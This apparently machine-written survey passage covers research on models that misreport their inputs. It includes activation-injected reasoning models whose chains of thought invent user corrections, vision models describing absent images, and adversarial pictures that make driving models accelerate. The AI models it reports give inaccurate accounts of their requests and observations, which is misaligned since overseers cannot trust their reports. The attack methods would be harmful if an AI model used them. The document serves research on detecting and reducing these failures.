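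An instruction can also put a concept into a model's activations. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B write a fixed sentence naming the object in a photograph, while telling it either to imagine a different concept or not to think about that concept. For 95–99% of concepts, activations at layers 37 to 61 matched the concept's vector more closely when the model was told to imagine it than when the model was told not to think about it. Because the sentence was fixed, the model could not say that it saw what it was imagining. Letting it describe the photograph freely under the same instruction to imagine would test whether it can report an imagined concept as something it sees, without anyone injecting that concept.

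## Confronting a model whose reading of its request has been altered

An injection can change what a model reports having been asked to do, as well as what it reports seeing. The request is part of the model's input, so misquoting it is the same kind of error as describing a pizza that isn't there. But the model should also check its work against the request. It can still notice that a false object added to a picture has nothing to do with its task, but if the injection changes its reading of the task, a wrong answer may look right to it.

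In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) tested this on six open reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, and four are Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its larger model, R1.

### A request for a haiku

Each prompt asked for a haiku (a three-line poem) about one of eight topics, such as a cellphone, a quark or a supernova. Ou chose topics that poets seldom write about, so that the models would have to compose a poem rather than recall one. Each topic had a fixed partner among the other seven, and that partner served as the injected topic.

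Ou made the injection by recording the activations a model forms when it is about to write a haiku about the partner topic, then adding them near the end of the prompt. The prompt's words stayed the same, and the intervention stopped before the model began its answer.

In some runs the model had to quote its request word for word, and in others it reasoned and wrote freely. When the prompt contained no warning, models quoted a request about the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic pair. For example, a model that had received "Write a haiku about a cellphone" quoted a request for a haiku about a quark. Four of the models reliably finished their poems within the length limit, and 95 of their 96 haikus were about the injected topic. These models' chains of thought started from that topic and never mentioned the real one.

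The effect was specific to the injected concept. R1-Qwen-7B, the smallest of the DeepSeek-trained models, gave words for that concept an average probability of 0.84 during its answer. When Ou injected a different concept, the model gave the same words an average probability of 0.05.

### Warnings in the prompt

Ou then added warnings to the prompt. One only hinted that something was off, another told the model to re-read the request and check its subject, and the most explicit named the true topic. The table shows what the four models wrote about, with 96 haikus in each row.

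| Warning | Injected topic only | Both topics | True topic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Re-read the request | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| Names the true topic | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |

Naming the true topic worked no better than the vague hint. The warnings mostly led the models to combine the two topics, as when R1-Qwen-32B wrote one haiku about both a supernova and blockchain. Ou had each model write three haikus per topic pair, and these were nearly always alike, so each row contains about as much information as 32 independent haikus. With a sample that small, the true recovery rate could be as high as 8%.

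The model did not necessarily do the right task even when it quoted its request correctly. In 90 of the warned cases, the quotation at least touched on the true topic, but in 83 of those the haiku did not follow it. An agent that correctly repeats its instructions to an overseer before starting could therefore still do the wrong task.

### A correction the user never made

In one published transcript, the user asked R1-Qwen-7B for a haiku about a quark, and the warning restated that request. The injected topic was "antibiotic".

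In its chain of thought, the model first writes, correctly, that the user "initially asked for a haiku about a quark". It then writes that the user "corrected themselves and said antibiotics". The model plans to acknowledge the mistake and repeat the corrected request, then writes a haiku about an antibiotic.

The prompt never mentioned antibiotics. The only part resembling a correction was the warning, which mentioned the quark again. The model described roughly the right kind of event but put the injected topic into it. Someone who read only the chain of thought would think the model was politely following the user's latest request, but anyone who compared it with the original request would see the error.

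In another chain, the user had asked for text about blockchain, and the injected topic was mitochondria. The model reasoned that the user "probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake", but it still wrote about mitochondria.

In 29% of 72 warned chains from R1-Qwen-7B, the model invented a mistake, correction or change of mind by the user. In the other 71%, it only asserted the injected topic. The invented stories appeared in 8% of chains after the vague warning, 33% after the instruction to re-read and 46% after the warning that named the topic. Ou interprets this pattern as confabulation, with the model inventing more as the truth becomes harder to ignore.

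The wording of the warnings may explain part of the increase. The most explicit one appears within the user's own message, begins "Wait, something is off" and then restates the request, so it reads much like a person correcting themselves. The vague warning doesn't restate the request, which gives the model less basis for saying that the user made a correction. The percentages are also approximate, because it is hard to tell an invented event from a loose paraphrase of the warning. A judge model classified the chains, and Ou, who independently classified 24 of them, agreed with it on 21.

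Reviewers who can see the prompt can tell that the answer is wrong but may still misjudge the cause. Ou showed Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking failures that occurred despite a warning, and asked whether the failing model had been modified or undertrained. All three blamed ordinary faults, such as too little training or shuffled training data. Ou then paired the topics at random, which removed a regular pattern that resembled a software bug. This time all three called the defect deliberate, but only Claude made activation steering a leading explanation.

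### Leaving the request and the warning untouched

In the main experiment, the altered part of the prompt included the topic word in the explicit warning. The injection might therefore have overwritten that word, leaving the model without a usable warning. To test this, Ou put the request and the warning first and altered only a neutral final instruction to quote the request. In these models, later positions in the text cannot change earlier ones, so both mentions of the true topic stayed intact. The quotation still named the injected topic in seven of eight cases.

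A corrupted word therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The model could read the true topic in two places and reported something else.

Using the same layout, Ou measured attention in R1-Qwen-7B and found that attention to the true topic was two to three times as strong with the injection as without it. Blocking this attention made the model lose the topic completely in ordinary runs, but in injected runs the model still wrote about the injected topic just as before. An overseer who inspected the attention pattern would see the model attending strongly to its instructions, even though what it retrieved made no difference to the answer.

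In another control, Ou asked for a haiku about the topic in the prompt instead of injecting it, and the warning named a different topic. R1-Qwen-7B followed the warning in six of eight cases, but it almost never followed the same warning when the topic was injected.

Ou concludes that the injection changes the model's belief about what the user asked. A simpler explanation also fits the results. The injected activations come from a model that is about to write about quarks, and they enter the network just before the answer begins. A model in that state might write "quark" wherever a topic belongs, in a quotation, a plan or a poem, without representing anything false about the user. The same difficulty arose with the speck of dust.

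Ou's comparison with ordinary steering counts somewhat against the simpler reading. A standard concept vector, added throughout the answer, either left the true topic in place or was so strong that the text broke down into repetition. It never produced both a coherent haiku and a misquoted request. But this vector differed from the main injection in content, timing and the layers it entered, so the comparison shows that crude steering is insufficient without establishing that the model holds a belief.

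### People who defend choices they did not make

Ou compares the invented stories to choice blindness, first demonstrated with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed immediately in 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned later, they detected no more than 26%. Their reasons were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices, and some referred to features that only the rejected face had.

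Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present this method as a continuation of earlier work on how people explain themselves. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their responses by inferring a plausible cause, without observing the actual one.

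Their review also covers an experiment closer to Ou's. Bem and McConnell led people to change an opinion, then asked them what they had thought a week earlier. People reported their new opinion as the one they had held then. Like the models, they described the past in a way that matched their altered state.

The comparison with choice blindness holds for the explanations, the only stage on which Ou bases it. In both cases, an experimenter changes something the speaker ought to know, asks about it, and receives a fluent account that fits the changed version. But the experimenters changed different things. Johansson's team changed the photograph, not people's memories, and most people accepted the photograph in front of them. In Ou's experiment, the text stayed the same while the model's internal state was changed, and the model contradicted the text in front of it.

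People may also notice more swaps than they mention. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested 64 participants on two computer versions of the task and later asked them to pick out the swapped trials. They identified about 65% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened during unreported swaps, which suggests surprise. Some had assumed that they pressed the wrong key or that the swap was part of the experiment. The evidence is weaker for faces, which the 2005 study used. Participants later identified only 29% of unreported face swaps, compared with 83% for colour photographs.

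People who fail to object to an altered choice may also still remember the original. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) altered some of the ratings that 88 people had given to faces. The participants overlooked about 41% of the changes, but when later asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one in only 3% of trials. Ou's models likewise still had the true topic available and sometimes mentioned it, but there is no evidence that they recognised the alteration without reporting it.

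A text-only version of choice blindness gives quite a different result from Ou's injection. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 15 language models to choose the better of two responses and explain why, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one. The models could check this claim because their earlier answers were still in the conversation. Nine models accepted it in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4–33%. When Wu asked for only a label, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%, although six models still rejected it nearly every time.

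Most models can use the text to reject a false statement about what they wrote. Ou's models also had the relevant text, but they were still misled once their activations had changed. In Lindsey's prefill test, changing earlier activations similarly led models to accept a planted word as one they had intended.

### Returning to the topic while being steered

A model can sometimes recover even when the injection continues throughout its answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and pushed their activations towards an unrelated concept at every token of the answer.

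In one example, the question was how to calculate probability and the concept was body positions. Llama-3.3-70B began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, with a stray reference to a law of optics. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this explicit way in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% of responses its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, none of the 7,892 responses contained a restart.

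The model can restart just from reading its own off-topic text, without detecting the injection, and steering hinders restarting. McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic openings from steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones.

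It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after correcting itself, because the steering still pushes it off topic. Steered text scored 8.7 on average with no on-topic passage before it, and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length written without steering. Text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may account for the rest, or some internal mechanism may help. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features did not lower it.

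A reminder helped much more here than in the haiku experiment. Llama-3.3-70B's recovery rate rose to 14.8% when the prompt included an instruction to stop and get back on track if the model noticed itself going off-topic.

### Why one model recovers and others do not

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Ou | McKenzie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Injected content | The state of a model about to write on another topic | One unrelated concept |
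| Timing | While the model reads the prompt | At every token of the answer |
| Models | Reasoning models, 7–32 billion parameters | Models without special reasoning training, 2–70 billion |
| Task | A haiku | A practical explanation |
| Recovery without a reminder | 0% | 3.8% in the largest model |
| Recovery with a reminder | 3–4% | 14.8% in the largest model |

The percentages measure different things. Ou counts haikus about the true topic alone, while McKenzie and colleagues count explicit restarts that improve the answer and miss any silent return to the topic. McKenzie and colleagues also set the steering strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 points. At that strength, some answers were mostly on topic from the start and had little to correct.

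The type of injection probably matters most. Steering towards body positions changes what the model writes but does not target its reading of the question, so its text clashes with its understanding of the task. In the haiku experiment, the injection alters the model's reading of the request, and the poem agrees with that altered reading. Ou explains the contrast with Lindsey's results in the same way, arguing that a model may notice a foreign concept by comparing it with its input, but has nothing reliable to compare it with if the injection has replaced its representation of that input. The control with the untouched request complicates this account because the original words were still available for comparison, though the model would have had to let them determine its answer.

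Later tokens can still draw on the altered activations at the end of the prompt, even though nothing altered Ou's models further once they started to write. Once a model had written that it needed a haiku about a quark, rereading its answer would also have confirmed the false request, whereas in Llama-3.3-70B rereading the answer exposed the problem.

A correction that arrives later may work better. In a small extension, Ou injected instructions, such as writing only in French or answering with a sonnet, instead of topics. Asking R1-Qwen-7B in a new message whether that was really the request did not help. Naming the true request restored the right output for all three instructions tested, although the chain of thought described this as the user changing their mind. Ou reports only one run for each condition, so this evidence is preliminary.

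The effects of size and training are also hard to separate. Only the 70-billion-parameter model recovered at a notable rate, and all of Ou's models are less than half that size. But in a few tests, a Qwen model without reasoning training reproduced the altered request only weakly, so reasoning training may make models more susceptible. Neither study included a frontier model.

The haiku findings come from one author, Ou, who used one fixed set of eight topic pairs and checked a language model's labels for the poems. Other researchers could test the main explanation by applying Ou's injection to Llama-3.3-70B while it answers the how-to questions. If the model still interrupted itself and returned to the question, its size or training would be the likelier reason for the difference. If it explained the wrong subject without interrupting itself, the likelier reason would be the type of injection.

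## Changing or removing the image to see whether the description follows

Injecting a concept and altering a request both change a model's activations but not its input. The complementary test changes or removes the image without editing the activations, so outsiders can run it on commercial models whose activations they cannot access.

### Questions about absent pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions that refer to a picture, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", but attached no picture. They call an answer a mirage if it describes the absent picture without any sign of doubt. This differs from object hallucination, in which a model adds false details to its description of a real picture.

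The questions cover 20 categories, with ten in each, from brain scans and tissue slides to licence plates, paintings and satellite views. The researchers did not mention in the prompt that the image was missing. If a question also made sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 judged the responses and counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

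GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The answers were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number as BYR 3342 and the size of a crowd as ninety-eight people. Asked about a tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, each listing features typical of that tissue.

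Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat applications than when software called the same models directly, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" brought them back. A program that records an attachment but fails to deliver it could send a model a similar prompt.

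The content of a mirage can also be alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but more answers named an illness, including heart attacks and skin cancer. Asking for a "final diagnosis" may have made the model more likely to name an illness.

Developers can evidently lower the rate. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a test that removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. OpenAI's older model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. This seems to conflict with the mirages that Asadi's team got from GPT-5, but the two tests used different questions and different definitions of failure, and Asadi's team also ran GPT models with reasoning switched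 off. A low rate on chart questions may not carry over to X-rays or licence plates.

### Descriptions that read the same with and without an image

A reader cannot identify a mirage by its style. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual details models gave when they had a picture and when they did not. A correct answer also does not show that the model used the picture.

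The researchers tested four leading models on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos, with and without the images and videos themselves. Without them, the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 44% without them. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so luck explains only part of the score without images.

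Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose further when the prompt named the benchmark. The name contains no information about what any picture shows, so the improvement must have come from something the model learned in training. It may have learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers are written, or its training data may have included some of the test questions.

Such regularities can be enough for a model to beat experts. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it outperformed the leading vision models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described visual findings, which it could not have based on seeing an image.

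The team then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. Only 23% of MicroVQA remained, and GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on those questions with the images restored, which is below chance. One likely reason is that the filter kept the questions whose wording had misled GPT-5.1, and the model would repeat those mistakes if it followed the wording even with the image. The remaining questions are probably also harder, so the low score does not show that the model ignored the images altogether. Asadi and colleagues also stress that they are not claiming models never use images.

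### An imagined picture or a guess phrased as a description

A mirage could arise in two ways. The model may form internal content resembling what a real picture would have produced, then report that content as something it saw, which would be a failure of reality monitoring. Alternatively, the model may guess the answer from the question and write a description to fit it, because answers to such questions usually contain one. In that case, the model would have no internal image to mistake for a real one.

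Asadi and colleagues argue that mirages involve more than ordinary guessing. They gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images, and in one condition they also told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell with this notice on all three benchmarks. On one of them, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the notice in 23 subjects and worse in five. The notice changes how the model answers, but the drop in accuracy is not evidence of an internal picture, because a model that has to guess and give reasons may reason more from the wording and rely less on learned patterns.

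Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, express the idea of an imagined picture as an equation:

p(a | q, ∅) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

The left side is the probability of answer a to question q when there is no image. The right side averages the model's answers over all possible images v, weighted by how likely each image is to accompany that question in the training data. So the model fills in the missing image from the question and answers about that image.

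The equation is an assumption about how models fill the gap, and their answers alone cannot confirm it. Suppose 60% of the slides that accompany questions about tissue show kidney and 40% show heart muscle. A model that filled in a slide at random in those proportions would answer "kidney" 60% of the time, but so would a model that had only learned that "kidney" is the answer to 60% of such questions.

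The repeated medical questions are better evidence, because Gemini 3 Pro gave many different diagnoses in response to the same prompt. The runs differed only in the random sampling of the output, so if the model imagined a definite picture, it did so while writing its answer rather than while reading the prompt.

Activations might provide more direct evidence. A model can also ignore a picture it has received, so in *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied two open vision-language models' responses to images. They asked each question with and without its picture. They labelled the response to the picture mirage-like if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if the model objected when the picture was missing. They then trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict the label from the activations.

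To keep the probes from relying on a question's topic, the researchers had another model reword each question four times, then trained the probes on pairs of rewordings that had the same picture and meaning but received different labels. A probe of the residual stream was right 72–75% of the time on radiology questions and 57–68% on two other sets, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the text of the responses was right 59–62% of the time on the radiology questions and 45–67% on the other sets. The activations therefore seem to contain some information beyond the text of the responses, at least for the radiology questions.

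Another kind of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the picture, and reached 96–97% on the radiology questions. The labels came from a similar comparison, which makes this result less impressive than it looks. If a model writes nearly the same response both times, its activations will probably be similar too, and the probe may detect only that the responses matched.

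Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that both accounts of mirages are right, for different questions. They call the two kinds "spurious images" and "textual biases". To tell which is at work, they measured how much the question alone helps a model:

PHI = log p(a\* | Q) − log p(a\* | Q∅)

Here a\* is the correct answer, Q is the question, and Q∅ is an uninformative prompt such as "What is the answer?" For one model, the average was 1.20 on university-level questions. With natural logarithms, this means reading the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On the radiology questions the average was −0.41, so reading the question made the correct answer about a third less probable. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that mirages about radiology must draw on something other than the text, namely a false image.

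Other explanations are possible. Many radiology questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that tends to answer "no" would often give the same answer with and without the picture. The researchers had also proposed that mixing the two kinds of mirage lowered the probes' accuracy, but training probes only on questions that seemed to need the picture did not improve it. They describe the division as a hypothesis and their evidence as correlational.

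An intervention could test whether a vision-language model that describes an object in a blank image is guessing or drawing on something like an imagined picture. The model still has image positions when the image is blank, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues have shown how to make a vector for a concept from pictures of it. Researchers could ask about the blank image and check whether, before the model names anything, its activations match the visual vector for the object it then describes. If they do, and if removing that vector changes the description, the model was probably drawing on something like an imagined picture. If only the vector for the word matches, the model more likely guessed.

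The removal step matters because a model's internal activity can appear visual but have little effect on its answers. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined three models that reason about pictures in internal vectors instead of words. The vectors barely changed when the researchers altered the picture, and replacing the vectors with zeros hardly affected accuracy.

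### Objects missing from an agent's scene

If an agent's task instructions mention something that is not there, that can also lead the agent to report it. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested this with planning tasks for simulated household robots. Each model received an instruction and a list of the objects in the scene, and had to return a set of goals, such as having the soap inside the washing machine.

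The researchers created mismatches between the instruction and the scene in four ways:

- Distractor added: the instruction also mentions an object that is not in the scene.
- Task object removed: the scene lacks something the task needs.
- Synonyms: the scene lists the same objects under other names, such as "pail" for "bucket".
- Contradiction: the whole scene comes from an unrelated task, so nothing the task needs is there.

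For each prompt, they checked whether the model's goals mentioned the absent objects or, for synonyms, the original names. The table gives the percentage of these that the goals mentioned, for nine of the 12 models in the more demanding of two simulators.

| Model | Distractor added | Task object removed | Synonyms | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.5 | 36.6 | 27.4 | 66.5 |
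| Gemma-2-9B | 81.0 | 46.6 | 28.3 | 66.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 72.7 | 47.6 | 17.1 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.0 | 46.7 | 21.8 | 60.1 |
| Mistral Large | 8.7 | 54.6 | 17.1 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 31.1 | 27.0 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2 | 45.5 | 36.6 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 | 50.9 | 7.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 20.1 |

The larger models mostly ignored distractors, but nearly all of them still made plans using objects that the task required but the scene lacked. Rates were much lower in the other simulator, where the instructions are closer to the goals the model has to write. In that simulator's contradictory scenes, GPT-4o mentioned 9.9% of the absent objects and Claude 3.5 Sonnet none. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

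The percentages include errors that may not be false perceptions. In one example, the instruction was to shelve some books without bumping into the printer, but there was no printer in the scene. The model added the goal of not touching the printer, which counts as a hallucination but would do no harm. Calling a pail a bucket also counts, though it poorly fits the usual meaning of "hallucination". More generally, a goal that involves a washing machine is not a report of having observed one. The model may just be following the instruction without checking it against the scene.

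In this design, a separate component turns the camera image into a list of objects, and the language model reads only that list. If the model plans to use a washing machine that isn't on the list, it has therefore failed to compare two pieces of text rather than misread the image. In a small comparison using only distractors, Chakraborty and colleagues gave three vision-language models the scene as an image, as text or as both. Gemma-3-12B mentioned 36.7% of the distractors with the image, 33.0% with the text and 24.1% with both, and the other two models showed the same order. Providing both forms seems to help a little, even when they contain much the same information.

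Telling a model about its error helped only partly. In contradictory scenes, general feedback lowered the rate at which Llama-3-8B planned with absent objects from 66% to 59%. Feedback that named the absent objects lowered it to 25%.

A plan can be wrong even if it mentions only real objects. When the scene had no washing machine, one model set the goal of turning on the shower instead. Another correctly wrote that there was no cat to pick up, then decided to pick up some clothes. An overseer who checked only whether the objects in each plan existed would have approved both.

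### Pictures altered too slightly for people to notice

An attacker can also change a picture so slightly that people do not notice, but the model's description of it changes. *ADVEDM* (2025) used such pictures to make a model overlook one object or report one that was not there. It tested models that drive a car or control a robot arm and write out their reasoning before they act.

One road scene showed a green light, a truck ahead and cars in the left lane. The model reasoned from the original picture that it should continue at a safe speed and keep its distance. When the picture was altered to hide vehicles, the model again noted the green light but reported "no vehicles or pedestrians ahead in the lane" and concluded that it could accelerate. When the picture was altered to add a pedestrian, the model described the green light correctly and decided to brake for the pedestrian, who was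 not in the original scene.

The results with a robot arm were similar. The original picture showed a CD on a toy car, a toy person and a triangle, and the model planned to remove the CD and put the toy person on the triangle. In one altered version, the model found everything except the triangle, so it planned to remove the CD and then wait for instructions. In another, it also reported a cup and decided to put the toy person in it.

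Earlier attacks of this kind scrambled most of the description. Given the road scene, a model might report a plate of fruit and a cat, then refuse to make a driving decision. Such a failure is easy to spot. When only one object is wrong, the reasoning fits the task and the decision follows from it, so a reader without the picture has little reason to suspect an error.

On two sets of 100 road scenes, hiding an object led to the intended wrong decision in 75% and 81% of cases on average, and adding one did so in 72% and 76%. For the robot arm, the figures were 69% and 65%. The published examples are cleaner than the typical case, though. When models described ordinary photographs, only about 67–72% of the other objects in their original descriptions still appeared after the alteration. An overseer with a reliable list of what should be in the scene might therefore notice that other objects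 were missing from the description. The researchers altered image files on their way to the model and left to future work whether changes to real objects could have the same effect.

This error has an external cause, unlike a mirage. As with an injection inside the encoder, the model's report presumably matches its internal representation of the scene, but that representation is wrong. Better source monitoring would not help, because the false pedestrian did enter through the camera image.

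A person who looks at the same file the model received will disagree with the model's description because the truck is still visible, which would not happen if the photograph had been swapped. The table lists what an overseer could expect to find in each case.

| Cause of the false content | If someone removes the picture | If a person looks at what the model received |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage | The false content stays, since it never depended on a picture | There is no picture |
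| Injected concept | The false content can stay, as it did with gray images | The picture lacks the concept |
| Imperceptibly altered picture | The false content should disappear | The picture shows the true scene |
| Swapped picture | The false content should disappear | The picture matches the description |

Removing the picture is a good test for mirages but a misleading one for altered pictures, because the description does follow the image and would pass even if it is wrong. Comparing the description with the picture works in both cases, but it requires a person or an independent system that isn't fooled by the same alteration. A second model with a similar encoder may make the same mistake.

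### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train vision-language models. Training minimises a loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the correct answer. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images, and show that the difference in average loss is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once the image V is also known. The difference is the information that the image adds. When the question makes the answer more predictable, a model loses less information by ignoring the image, so there is less pressure on it to use the image. Suppose a question has two possible answers and its wording makes one of them 90% likely. The uncertainty is then 0.47 bits, so a model that ignores the image loses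 at most 0.47 bits. If the wording made both answers equally likely, the model could lose a full bit.

In ordinary training data, each question comes with a suitable image, so the loss never penalises a confident answer about a blank or unrelated picture.

Ahmed and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. They first train the component that connects the image encoder to the language model, so that it better distinguishes the right image for a question from wrong ones. They then train the language model on each question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind, and one from another field. For the last three, the correct response is to say that the image is blank or does not show what the question is about.

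The team counts any answer that treats a blank or wrong picture as the evidence as a mirage, which is a wider definition than Asadi's. A judge model compared each response with a caption of the picture that the tested model had actually received. On 1,000 new groups of questions, the mirage rate of ten open models ranged from 45% to 88% before training and from 3% to 18% afterward, across 15 training runs. Compared with human labels, the judge tended to count too many mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

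The averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show which errors remained.

| Picture shown with the question | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| From another field | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, but of the same kind | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The hardest case is a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, because the model has to detect that it is not the image the question is about. This case may also be the most dangerous in practice, since a mix-up of patients' scans would produce it.

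Further experiments on the same model show that the training needs both missing and mismatched pictures. The table gives results for the second stage alone, on a separate set of 500 questions.

| Training examples | Mirages | Refusals on right pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Right pictures only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Right and blank pictures | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Right pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |
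| Right, blank and both kinds of wrong picture | 6.1% | 22.2% |

Training only on correct pictures made mirages far more common. The style of the training answers may explain part of this, because a reply of a word or two is too short to point out a problem with the picture. Just instructing the untrained model to answer directly raised its mirage rate to 89.9%. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid pictures did not teach it to check whether a picture was valid.

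The improvement carried over to MMStar, a benchmark the team had not trained on, where mirages fell from 38% to 5% and accuracy stayed about the same. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on the picture, training made no measurable difference. There is also no reason to expect the training to protect against the pictures in *ADVEDM*, because each one shows what the question asks about.

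Simpler methods also reduce mirages, but they hurt performance on valid pictures more. Instructing Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline when the picture does not support an answer reduced its mirage rate to 7%, but the model then refused 38% of questions with valid pictures. A separate program that blocks questions whose picture does not seem to match did as well as one of the trained models, with a 6% mirage rate and slightly fewer refusals. However, the program can only discard answers, and with it the model correctly answered 38% of questions with valid pictures, compared with 45% after training and 55% originally.

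The side effects of training were also unpredictable. Across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed only in their random starting point, refusals on valid pictures ranged from 3.5% to 25%. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44% of valid pictures, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. The runs with the fewest mirages tended to refuse the most. Operators can shift this balance after training by making the model less likely to start a refusal. In one run, this lowered refusals from 29% to 10% and left mirages at 10%.

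Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often pictures are missing. If they were missing from 100 of 10,000 requests, then at the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training would prevent about 74 mirages but add about 1,200 refusals of valid pictures, or roughly 16 for each mirage prevented. A hospital might accept that if a refusal only sends the scan to a radiologist, but a robot that stops at every sixth or seventh valid image would be of little use.

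## Testing whether a model remembers where information came from

A model can confuse its sources even when nobody has altered its activations or input. A long conversation mixes the user's words, the model's own words, documents, and program output, and the model may later have to say where a given item came from. Researchers test whether it can by recording the source of each item and then asking the model to identify it.

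### Words the model copied and words it made up

Ranjan and colleagues adapted a task that psychologists use with people. In half of the trials, the model receives two words and copies the second. In the other half, the second word is blank and the model generates one. The model also rates how closely the two words are related. It then labels the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rates its confidence from 1 to 6. The six open models were four versions of Gemma 3 with 12 or 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, and Llama 4.

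In one experiment, the question about the source came before the next pair, either in the same message as the pair or two messages later. All six models correctly identified all of their own words. The message with the blank was still recent, which makes this result less impressive.

Results for supplied words varied more. Llama 3.3 reached 100% in one version of the task, while the standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma fell to 48%. Many of the errors came after the model wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one. Calling that word "internal" is arguably correct, so Ranjan's team treats copying as a separate step that can fail before the model judges a word's source. Copying failures don't explain all the errors, though. When the researchers spread the task over several messages, this Gemma model copied far more words correctly, but its accuracy on the correctly copied words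 dropped from 100% to 54%.

A second experiment delayed the questions about sources until the model had worked through 10 or 20 pairs. Each question gave the first word of a pair, so the model had to find the pair and check whether the second word had been supplied. The table shows average accuracy across the six models.

| | Supplied words | The model's own words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
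| No feedback | 76% | 38% | 57% |
| Feedback after every trial | 57% | 57% | 57% |

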